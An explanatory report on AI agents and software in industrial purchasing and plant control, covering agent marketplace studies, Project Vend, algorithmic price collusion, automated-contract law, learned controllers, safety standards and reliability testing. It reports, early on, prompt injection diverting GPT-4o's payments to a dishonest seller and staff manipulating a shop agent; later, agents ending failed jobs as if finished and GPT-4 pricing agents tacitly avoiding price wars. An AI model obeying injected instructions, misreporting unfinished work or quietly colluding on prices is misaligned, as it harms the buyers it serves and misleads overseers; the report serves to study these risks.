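Some models came close to the best possible result when the search returned only the three best-matching businesses. But with 100 search results instead of three, customers' total score fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality.

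The team then let some businesses cheat with invented awards, false customer numbers, scare stories about competitors and hidden instructions (prompt injection). Prompt injection diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic, though it was among the worst models at coping with a long list. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. With any model, a plant can avoid the bias towards early offers by having its software hold all bids until the deadline and score them with a formula, as in the example with three suppliers.

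For a month in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that the model quickly found suppliers of unusual products but lost money by selling below cost and giving discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The employees enjoyed misleading it, so they probably tested it harder than an ordinary supplier would.

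The shop's instructions also set a purchasing limit that was too vague. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the passage, which states that the machine held about 30 of each product and that the agent should not place orders "excessively larger than this". The model had to decide what "excessively" meant, which a hard limit of 40 in the ordering system would have made unnecessary.

In a second phase, newer models with better tools made the business profitable, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because the model, tools and procedures all changed, the result doesn't show how much each helped. The agent remained open to manipulation and made legal errors, The Decoder reports. In one case it was willing to fix a price for onions months ahead until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans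 onion futures.

Anthropic also let Claude agents trade on behalf of its staff. One employee allowed an agent to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. In an exchange that Anthropic published, the agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The offer was within the spending limit, but nobody could have predicted the choice. The plant's rule that its agent may buy only catalogue parts guards against such surprises.

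### High prices without an agreement

Suppliers' programs may also set prices too high without deceiving anyone. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) simulated two competing sellers whose programs learned by trial and error. Each program kept a table estimating the profit from every possible price, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and updated the table after each round. The programs couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

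The economists measured the result by

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 when the sellers price like a single monopolist. The two programs averaged about 0.85. If each seller would earn €10,000 a month in competition and €20,000 in a cartel, they would earn about €18,500.

A seller can normally gain by undercutting a high price. To see why these programs didn't, the economists forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and both returned to the old level over several rounds. The programs had learned that a cut starts a short price war, which costs more than the extra sales are worth. With four sellers, the figure fell to about 0.56, still well above the competitive level.

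Critics question how much of this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, although a company could do much of the training in a simulator. Demand and costs also stayed constant, and both sellers used the same learning method. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, found that programs can reach high prices even when they ignore future profits and so have no reason to fear a price war. When the programs also worked out what their other prices would have earned, prices fell to competitive levels. Some apparent collusion may therefore result from poor learning, but buyers pay the same high prices in either case.

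The objection about time does not apply to language models, because they already have some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and their written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. Adding a reminder to their instructions that undercutting sells more goods lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. A supplier could therefore raise its prices without intending to collude, by changing a sentence in its agent's instructions.

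The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted pricing software. This fits the simulations. However, the economists had to infer each station's adoption from sudden changes in its pricing behaviour.

Competition law in Europe and the United States mainly forbids agreements between competitors, so programs that arrive at high prices separately may be legal. The plant therefore has to protect itself. It can invite more suppliers and compare their offers with past prices and the cost of steel. It can also keep bids secret, since a program can't retaliate against price cuts it can't detect. Secrecy conflicts with some auction systems, which encourage lower bids by showing suppliers how they rank.

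### When a machine's order binds its owner

Suppose the plant needs ten bearings, and its software writes the quantity with three decimal places, as "10.000". Another of the plant's programs follows the German convention, reads the point as a thousands separator, and orders 10,000 bearings from supplier C. The spending limit also fails to stop the order, and C's system accepts it within a second. At €240 each, the plant appears to owe €2.4 million instead of €2,400.

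The plant can't get out of the contract merely by showing that no person saw the order. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national laws. Under it, a contract is not invalid just because software made it without human review. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes the software's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, so the order for 10,000 is the plant's.

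The model law also has an article on unexpected actions. C may not rely on the order if the plant could not reasonably have expected its software to place it, and if C knew, or should have known, that the plant did not expect it. The second condition looks easy to meet if the plant has never bought more than 40 bearings at a time, but harder if C regularly sold thousands to similar customers. The first could cause the plant more trouble, because C could argue that the plant should have expected the mistake if its own tests had shown the software confusing decimal points. The model law applies only in countries that have enacted it, and a country may leave this article out.

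Singapore's Court of Appeal took a different approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut its software off from outside market prices. The trading company B2C2 had programmed its software to quote an extreme price when it found too few orders to calculate a normal one. The exchange then automatically sold other customers' bitcoin to B2C2 at a rate about 250 times better for B2C2 than usual. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

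In Singapore, a contract can fail if one party knew the other was mistaken about its terms. Since no person at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, the court asked what the programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades. It considered whether he had expected that only a mistaken trader would accept the extreme price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. The majority decided that he had not, and held Quoine in breach of contract. It also regarded the customers' mistake as one about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades. One judge dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

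For the bearings, the result under the court's test depends on the state of mind of whoever programmed C's order system. If that person wrote it to accept any order from a customer with good credit and never thought about mistaken quantities, C had no guilty knowledge and the plant may have to pay. If the programmer made the system accept absurdly large orders instantly so that buyers couldn't correct them, the plant has a strong defence. The plant also has one advantage over Quoine, since a wrong quantity is plainly a mistake about a term of the contract.

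The two approaches could therefore give opposite results on the same facts. The carelessness of C's programmer helps C under the Singapore test, but C's records of the plant's usual orders count against C under the model law. The Singapore test is also hard to apply to language models, because the court dealt with deterministic programs, which did only what a programmer had told them to do. If a language-model agent had accepted the order for C, the agent's programmer might have had no belief about such an order.

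The plant and its suppliers can settle most of this beforehand in an ordinary written contract. The contract could say that an order for more than 50 bearings takes effect only when a named buyer confirms it, and that either side may cancel an obvious error within one working day. C's system would then hold the order for 10,000 and send the quantity and total price to a person at the plant, who would only have to read them.

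## Letting software adjust a running plant

A chemical process keeps heating up while people decide what to do, so there isn't time for a person to review each adjustment, as there is when a supplier holds a doubtful order. Controllers therefore adjust pumps such as P-417 every few seconds without approval. Newer software can take over more of this work, from recommending a flow to setting the motor's speed.

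### How a feedback loop works

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target called the set point, and makes a correction, over and over. Suppose P-417 delivers 100 cubic metres of water an hour at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and every extra 15 revolutions per minute add one cubic metre. When an operator raises the set point to 110, the controller repeatedly changes the speed by

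gain × (set point − measured flow).

With a gain of 7.5, each step removes half the remaining error, so the flow goes from 100 to 105, 107.5 and 108.75. With a gain of 15, it reaches 110 in one step. With a gain of 30, it overshoots to 120, then swings between 100 and 120 forever.

Delay makes a control loop less stable. If each reading reaches the controller one step late, even a gain of 15 leaves the flow swinging between 100 and 120, because the controller corrects the same error twice. With a gain of 7.5, the flow still settles at 110 after a small overshoot. The stock formula that ignored bearings on order also failed because it corrected the same error twice.

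Most industrial loops use PID control, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and how quickly the error is changing. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to choose set points for the loops below it.

### Advice, set points and direct control

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three ways of adding AI to such a plant, which differ most in what happens when the software freezes.

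| What the software does | For P-417 | If the software freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | It recommends a flow of 90, and an operator enters the number or ignores it | The operator carries on without advice |
| Changes the set point within bounds | It sets any flow from 85 to 115, and the local controller adjusts the speed | The local controller holds the last flow |
| Drives the equipment directly | It sets the motor's speed or a valve's opening | The speed stays the same even if the flow changes |

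Direct control therefore needs a timer in the local controller, so that the controller resumes control of the pump if no new command arrives within, say, ten seconds. The timer won't help if the software keeps sending wrong commands.

### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa's own software directly controls valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. PID and advanced process control had not managed this part of the column, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could suddenly upset the balance.

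Engineers trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the plant, then checked its choices against past records and live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,000 chances to catch a bad recommendation.

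The software set the valves itself for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator had to take over, and all the product met its specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to an ENEOS manager, by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years without a problem traced to the model.

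Yokogawa (2023) reports that the software cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this refers to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. If that was, for example, a tenth of the column's steam, total steam use would have fallen by 4%. The comparison is with earlier operation, so changes in raw material or output could explain part of the difference. Yokogawa sells the software and sponsored Control Global's article.

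The long record is good evidence that the controller handles ordinary conditions, including changes of season and maintenance work, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, four years without one is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 16 months.

### Cooling buildings and data centres

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer comparison. Software from DeepMind and Google chose set points and switched equipment on and off in two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the software and a rule-based controller from the equipment maker Trane ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared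 hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

The software cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with Trane's rules. Engineers had tuned those rules beforehand, so the saving might be larger in an ordinary building. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the software saved least in hot weather with high demand, so a plant in a hot climate might save less.

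Every five minutes, the software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings within 59 fixed limits. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on measurements such as temperatures, which had another 24 limits. The software rejected a combination if the average prediction, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks, broke a limit. Suppose chilled water must stay below 8°C, and the networks predict 7.7°C with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. With a margin of two standard deviations, the software would treat this as 8.1°C and reject the combination.

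The software could guarantee that it stayed within the 59 limits on its settings, but it could reliably meet the other 24 limits only if the networks' predictions were right. Both the software and Trane's controller sometimes broke those 24, partly because some were too tight. The 59 limits also occasionally conflicted, leaving no permitted setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that control returns to the existing rules when no safe action is available.

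The networks also had trouble learning from past records. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use fairly well from the weather and the load alone. Their predictions hardly changed when the settings did, so they were useless for choosing settings. The team had to test for this separately because the networks' average error was low.

The claims for data centres are larger but rest on weaker comparisons. Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut its cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because Google may have used another kind of predictive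 control.

Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on recorded data so that the controller did not have to experiment on live equipment. In 2,000 hours of tests at a working data centre, it saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. The tests totalled about 83 days, too short to cover a full year's weather. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed. It also warns that simplified assumptions about load make savings look larger in simulations.

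Companies continued to announce new systems in 2026. In June, Honeywell introduced control-room software for Borouge International (*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026). The chemical company Evonik wrote in November that AI was helping its Oxeno business save energy and reduce carbon dioxide. These announcements show where companies are heading, but only a comparison like the one with Trane's controller would show how much the software contributes.

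### Small steps that add up

At the 2026 Hannover fair, Dell demonstrated a system built around a centrifuge at New Belgium Brewing in Colorado, IoT Analytics reports. The machine's controller sent live data to a language model, which looked for values outside their permitted range and triggered small changes through the supervisory control system. A Dell representative said that a company might, for example, let the software change a parameter by up to 10% and notify an operator afterwards, but require a person for anything larger. The brewery's actual limits may differ. Official advice against using language models for safety decisions would also rule out letting the model make any change that safety depends on.

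Like the ordering agent's limit per order, a limit of 10% per change doesn't limit the total change. If each change is 10% of the current value, seven permitted steps could raise P-417's flow from 100 to 195 cubic metres an hour (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). At one step every five minutes, this would take about half an hour. The pump would probably reach its maximum speed first, but a temperature set point might have no such physical limit nearby.

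The plant therefore also needs a cumulative limit, measured from a fixed reference such as the last value an operator approved. With a cumulative limit of 15%, the software could raise the flow from 100 to 110 and then only to 115. If the operator accepts 115 as the new reference without asking why the flow rose, the software can raise it by up to another 15%.

Both limits can still allow some harmful changes. Software that moves the flow up and down by 10% every minute stays within them but wears out the equipment, so the plant should also cap the number of changes per hour. If the software slows all 1,000 pumps by 10%, each change is allowed, but the plant loses about a tenth of its cooling water flow. Only a limit on the combined flow would prevent that.

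### Limits and a simpler controller

P-417's local controller can enforce such bounds as hard limits by refusing any set point outside the range from 85 to 115.

Fixed bounds work less well when a process responds slowly. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, very tight bounds can remove the benefit of using AI. Looser bounds may not prevent an accident, because the process can keep moving towards danger after the controller's output changes.

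Suppose a reactor must stay below 60°C. Its temperature is rising by 1°C a minute and will keep rising at that rate for eight minutes after the cooling pumps speed up. The backup therefore has to speed up the pumps by the time the reactor reaches 52°C. If the temperature is rising by only half a degree a minute, the backup can step in as late as 56°C. The temperature at which the backup steps in has to depend on how fast the reactor is heating up and how quickly the backup can stop the rise.

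The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this idea. A complex controller normally runs the process. A monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still bring the process back to safety, and switches to it before that becomes impossible. In the reactor example, a learned controller could save energy in normal operation. The monitor would switch to the simpler controller at 52°C or 56°C, depending on the rate of warming, and the simpler controller would hold the pumps at a high, fixed flow. This protects the reactor whatever made the learned controller go wrong, as long as the monitor and the simpler controller work.

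When the simpler controller takes over, it should start from the pump's current speed, because a sudden jump could send a pressure surge through the pipes. It should stay in control until someone has found the cause of the handover, or the plant may switch back and forth between the two controllers. If the AI running the column at Yokkaichi is ever unavailable, operators will presumably have to adjust the two valves every 15 minutes again.

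A monitor can also look for conditions that the training data did not cover. The ISO/IEC report warns that checking each measurement against a simple range is unlikely to find all of them. For example, the training data may include hot weather and low production separately but never together. The network's own confidence is also an unreliable test, because it can be high when the network is wrong.

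### A risk calculation and a shared sensor

If the controllers fail, the plant still has its safety system, which should have its own sensors, logic and final equipment, such as a valve that shuts off the reactor's feed. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for such systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Spyrosoft, a software company, explains that safety functions have four integrity levels, based on how likely they are to fail. For functions that rarely have to act, level 1 requires fewer than one failure in 10 demands, and each higher level lowers that limit tenfold, to fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4.

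Say that loss of cooling threatens to overheat the reactor once in ten years, and the company will tolerate an accident at most once in 10,000 years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to act in time in 10% of cases. The safety system fails in 0.5% of cases, which puts it at level 2. If these failures are independent, the expected frequency of accidents is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 per year,

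or one in 20,000 years, which meets the target.

Accidents become more likely if a learned controller causes overheating more often. If the plant overheated once a year, there would be one accident every 2,000 years with the same alarm and safety system. A trial of a few years cannot rule out an increase in overheating. If four years without overheating were the only evidence, the plant's operators would have to allow for 0.75 overheating events a year, or about one accident every 2,700 years.

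Now suppose the plant saves money by using one temperature sensor for both the alarm and the safety system. About once in 50 years, the sensor sticks at a normal reading. Fitters test it once a year, so a stuck sensor goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the reading is false 1% of the time. If cooling fails while the sensor is stuck, neither the alarm nor the safety system responds.

| Situation | Accidents per year | Average interval |
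|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 | 20,000 years |
| Alarm and safety system share the sensor | 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.005) | About 950 years |
| The controller shares it too, and sticking leads to overheating | 0.02 | 50 years |

In the last case, the sensor both causes the danger and hides it. The controller receives a steady reading of 45°C, so it slows the pumps to save energy and the reactor overheats. The alarm and the safety system receive the same reading, so they provide no protection even if everything else in them works.

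Separate sensors remove this weakness. With three, the safety system can use the middle reading, so one stuck sensor does no harm. They can still fail together if they share a power supply, or if a fitter calibrates all three against the same faulty instrument. Comparing them with a different measurement helps. When only one chiller was running in the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the sensor at its outlet and the one in the common pipe should have given nearly the same temperature. The readings often differed because the sensors had drifted.

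### When stopping is dangerous

The safe state for a heater is usually off, but a reactor that produces its own heat may need cooling long after its feed stops. In that case, switching off the cooling pumps would cause the accident that the safety system is meant to prevent, so the system should stop the feed and keep the pumps running.

Designers also choose what each valve does when power fails. A spring can open a cooling-water valve, for example, and another can close a fuel valve. The cooling-water pumps need electricity, so the plant may also need a diesel pump or a raised water tank.

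The rule that stops P-417 when its vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second also needs an exception. Stopping one pump to save its bearing makes sense if a spare starts automatically, but if a faulty update made every vibration reading too high, the same rule would stop all 1,000 pumps. The plant could limit how many pumps the rule may stop at once and, beyond that number, shut off the reactor's feed and let the pumps run. This might ruin a pump, which would cost €50,000, but an overheated reactor could kill people.

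Software that adjusts a running plant needs two separate stop commands. One disconnects the software and returns control to a simpler controller, and operators should be able to use this command whenever they have doubts. The other shuts down the process in a fixed order. An unnecessary shutdown loses production and leads to a restart, which makes unusual demands on equipment and operators.

### What the standards allow

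ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A network decides when to shut off the feed |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but can't make its decisions | Software checks the condition of the shut-off valve |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool drafts or checks the shutdown logic |
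| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the reactor nears its limit |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of separation and limits | Software compiles the monthly energy report |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional requirements and tests. For class III, no known method yet reduces the risk enough. Deep-learning models usually belong to class II or III.

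At level D, the existing approach to reducing risk is enough for all three classes. At the other levels, the report has no acceptable route for class III, and training must end before the software goes into use. A learned controller for the reactor's cooling would probably be at level C, because it could change how often the safety system has to act. The plant would need to show that the controller belongs to class II, or restrict it so tightly that it moves to level D. Daily retraining on live data, which Luo and colleagues used in their buildings, would be allowed only at level D.

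These are suggestions, because a technical report sets no requirements. The binding text is still the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the main parts of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, whose wording may change, the third edition will apply to class I software, and to class II software together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft covers only the hardware that runs the software.

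The new specification is not finished either. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the specification's first part as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and for AI that helps develop safety functions.

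### Can anyone certify a learned component?

Engineers normally check safety software against a specification of what it must do in every case. A neural network learns most of its behaviour from examples, so that behaviour has no such specification. The dispute is over whether other evidence can replace the specification.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes adapting AMLAS, an existing method in which developers build a structured safety argument covering each stage of a component's development, to reinforcement learning. For a reactor controller, developers would have to show which emergencies the training covered, how the controller performed in them and what happens outside those conditions. The argument must also cover the surrounding plant, so a good result in a simulator would not be enough.

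*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) offers a different route, drawn from the car industry. Much like Simplex, it pairs an AI component that is hard to verify with a simpler monitor and a verified way of reaching a safe state. In its example, the AI performs a function at level D, the strictest of the industry's four levels, and the monitor meets only level B. However, under the industry's rules for dividing a level D requirement between two parts, a level B monitor is sufficient only if the other part also meets level B, so the AI would still need the certification that is in dispute. A monitor that met level D by itself would avoid this problem, but the engineers would then have certified the monitor and not the AI.

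Anton Alexeev, a functional-safety specialist at the consultancy Gofore, is more sceptical. In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), he expects learned software to be ready for safety functions at about the time an AI app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He also asks how much testing would be enough, which statistics can partly answer. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails in fewer than one in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 independent tests without a failure. For one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. A simulator can run that many in a day, but the result applies to the plant only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones in kind and frequency. Engineers also have to start the count again each time they retrain the software.

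Alexeev's objection is strongest against a network that decides by itself whether to shut off the reactor's feed. A fixed temperature limit is easy to verify and probably works as well for that decision, so the plant would gain little by certifying a network. A learned component is easier to justify where no simple rule exists, such as when recognising from a camera image that a person is near a moving machine. The chemical plant can let a learned controller save energy within hard limits while a conventional safety system protects the reactor. The plant then has to certify only the safety system.

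## Testing before and after release

A conventional safety system limits the harm a learned controller can do to the reactor, but it doesn't stop the controller from wasting energy or the maintenance agent from booking the wrong crew. To find out how often such errors happen, the chemical plant can test its software in seven stages, each giving the software more influence over real equipment.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should stop progress |
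|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the software decides on past data | Missed faults, false alarms, broken rules | How the plant would have answered a different decision | Error rates above the limits set beforehand |
| Simulation: it acts on a computer model of the plant | Behaviour in rare emergencies, effects of delay | Anything the model leaves out | Any breach of a hard limit |
| Hardware in the loop: the real controller runs a simulated pump | Wrong units, late messages, timers that fail | Wear, and what people do | The controller accepts a forbidden command, or doesn't take over when the connection drops |
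| Shadow running: it decides on live data, but nobody carries the decisions out | Missing data, disagreements with planners | The consequences of its decisions | Inspections show that the planners were usually right |
| Action with approval | Whether its work orders are usable, and whether approvers notice errors | How it performs without approvers | Approvers miss too many planted errors |
| Action alone on a few pumps | Problems that approvers had been quietly fixing | Rare failures, effects of the whole fleet acting at once | Any action outside its permissions |
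| Wider release | Fleet-wide effects, such as a rush of orders | Conditions that have not yet occurred | A fallback threshold is reached |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the tests begin and reporting each measure separately. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a project may decide that 88% is close enough to 90%, or overlook a bad result for emergencies because the average is good.

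Planted errors are mistakes that staff deliberately add to the software's proposals and withdraw before anyone acts on them. If approvers catch 38 of 40, the plant can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 85% of similar errors. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also measures how often reviewers reject correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

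A trial in which the software acts alone on a few pumps gives little evidence about missed faults. If the plant runs the trial on 20 pumps with spares beside them for three months, it should expect fewer than one failure, even without monitoring. The trial is more useful for finding practical problems, such as duplicate work orders. The plant could then extend the software to 100 pumps, then 400, then all 1,000, waiting at each step for at least one full cycle of ordering and repair.

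### What a replay leaves out

Suppose the records show that a planner had the bearing in P-417 replaced on day 20 and the pump kept running. In a replay, the software chooses day 35 instead. The records contain no breakdown between day 20 and day 35, because the pump already had a new bearing. A careless evaluator would score the late repair as harmless.

Replays of control decisions have the same problem. If the software would have raised the flow at noon, the temperature recorded at 12:05 and every later reading still show how the plant behaved without the software in control.

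Replay works better when decisions barely affect the data. Alibaba could train its stock software on past sales because warehouse reorders seldom change how much customers buy, unless the product runs out. Replay can also test whether software recognises a fault that a fitter later confirmed, since the software's diagnosis doesn't change what the fitter found.

Shadow running uses live data but has a similar gap. A shadow ordering agent starts each week with the stock that the planner's orders produced, so its mistakes never build up. The rule that ignored goods on order would look slightly wrong each week, but the endless swings between 4 and 12 bearings would appear only once the agent placed the orders itself.

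### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds in 95% of jobs and the jobs are independent, its chance of completing 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to succeed in about 99.5% of jobs.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this kind of reliability called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

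(number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts).

With eight successes in ten attempts, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Here pass@5 is 100% because only two attempts failed. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not ordering, where the plant would have to pay for the wrong bearings too.

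In customer-service tasks for a shop, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61⁸). The agent therefore almost always completed some tasks and almost always failed others.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

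| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks completed all 20 times | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |

A plant might prefer GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.4 for work the agent does without approval, even though Astra succeeds less often. If the plant can identify the jobs that Astra always fails, it can give those jobs to people, whereas someone has to check every job done by an agent that fails unpredictably.

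An agent may fail a task every time because the test itself is faulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

A failed job can also look finished. In 81% of the failed attempts that Li, Ko and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed a record and ended the conversation normally. In 43%, the database contained a change that should not have been there. A test of the maintenance agent should therefore compare the whole database with the correct result, including the records of pumps that weren't part of the job.

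Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The plant should therefore test different wordings of the same request, such as "P-417 is rattling again" and "Investigate abnormal vibration on P-417". Neither of the study's two benchmarks covers industrial work, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a plant.

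### Thirty thousand decisions without an error

Suppose the plant wants to show that its software makes an error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* independent decisions without an error would be 0.9999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 decisions, so that many decisions without an error would support the claim with 95% confidence.

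Good software can easily fail a test that allows no errors. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of making 30,000 decisions without an error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for tests that allow some errors. By that formula, if the measured error rate is half the permitted rate, the plant needs about 77,000 decisions to confirm that the software meets the target.

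Even one error raises the number of decisions required from 30,000 to about 47,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) finds that, under the most cautious of the assumptions it compares, no number of later successes restores an assessor's 95% confidence after a single failure. A plant that finds an error should therefore investigate its cause before collecting more error-free decisions.

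Testing several limits at once also takes more data. If six claims each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%. Reaching 95% for all six by the simple method in *R-BED* requires about 99.2% confidence in each, which raises the required clean run from 30,000 decisions to about 48,000.

With 1,000 pumps and one decision per pump per day, the plant would reach 30,000 decisions in a month. But the decisions would not be independent, because the same model makes all of them, for similar pumps in the same weather. If the model misreads a certain type of sensor only in hard frost, an error-free July provides no evidence about that fault, and in January the model may misread the sensors on hundreds of pumps on the same morning. Decisions about the same pump are also similar from day to day. If 30 days of decisions about a pump amount to a single test, the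 plant has only 1,000 tests and, if none fails, can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 330.

The plant can learn more by varying test conditions than by repeating the same tests. The tests need to cover different seasons, loads, pump types and faults, with enough cases of each to reveal a weakness.

### Do benchmark rankings carry over?

A supplier may cite its product's public ranking. The competition based on the maintenance benchmark AssetOpsBench tested whether such rankings predict performance on new tasks. Patel and colleagues scored entries on 11 public tasks, then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving types of equipment not covered by the public ones. One track tested planning and the other carrying out a plan.

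Rank correlation measures agreement between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, although average scores fell from 54% to 43%. For carrying out plans, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, with the public leader falling from 73% to 45% and two teams rising from 45% to 64%.

The second result is too imprecise to show that public rankings are useless. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues report a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45. Each of the 11 tasks counts for about nine percentage points, so the leader's score fell by the equivalent of three tasks. Choosing each team's best public entry also favours lucky entries, so planning scores were likely to fall somewhat even if the hidden tasks were no harder.

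A scoring mistake also affected the final ranking. One part of the score was meant to count for 10%, but it had almost no effect because it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place.

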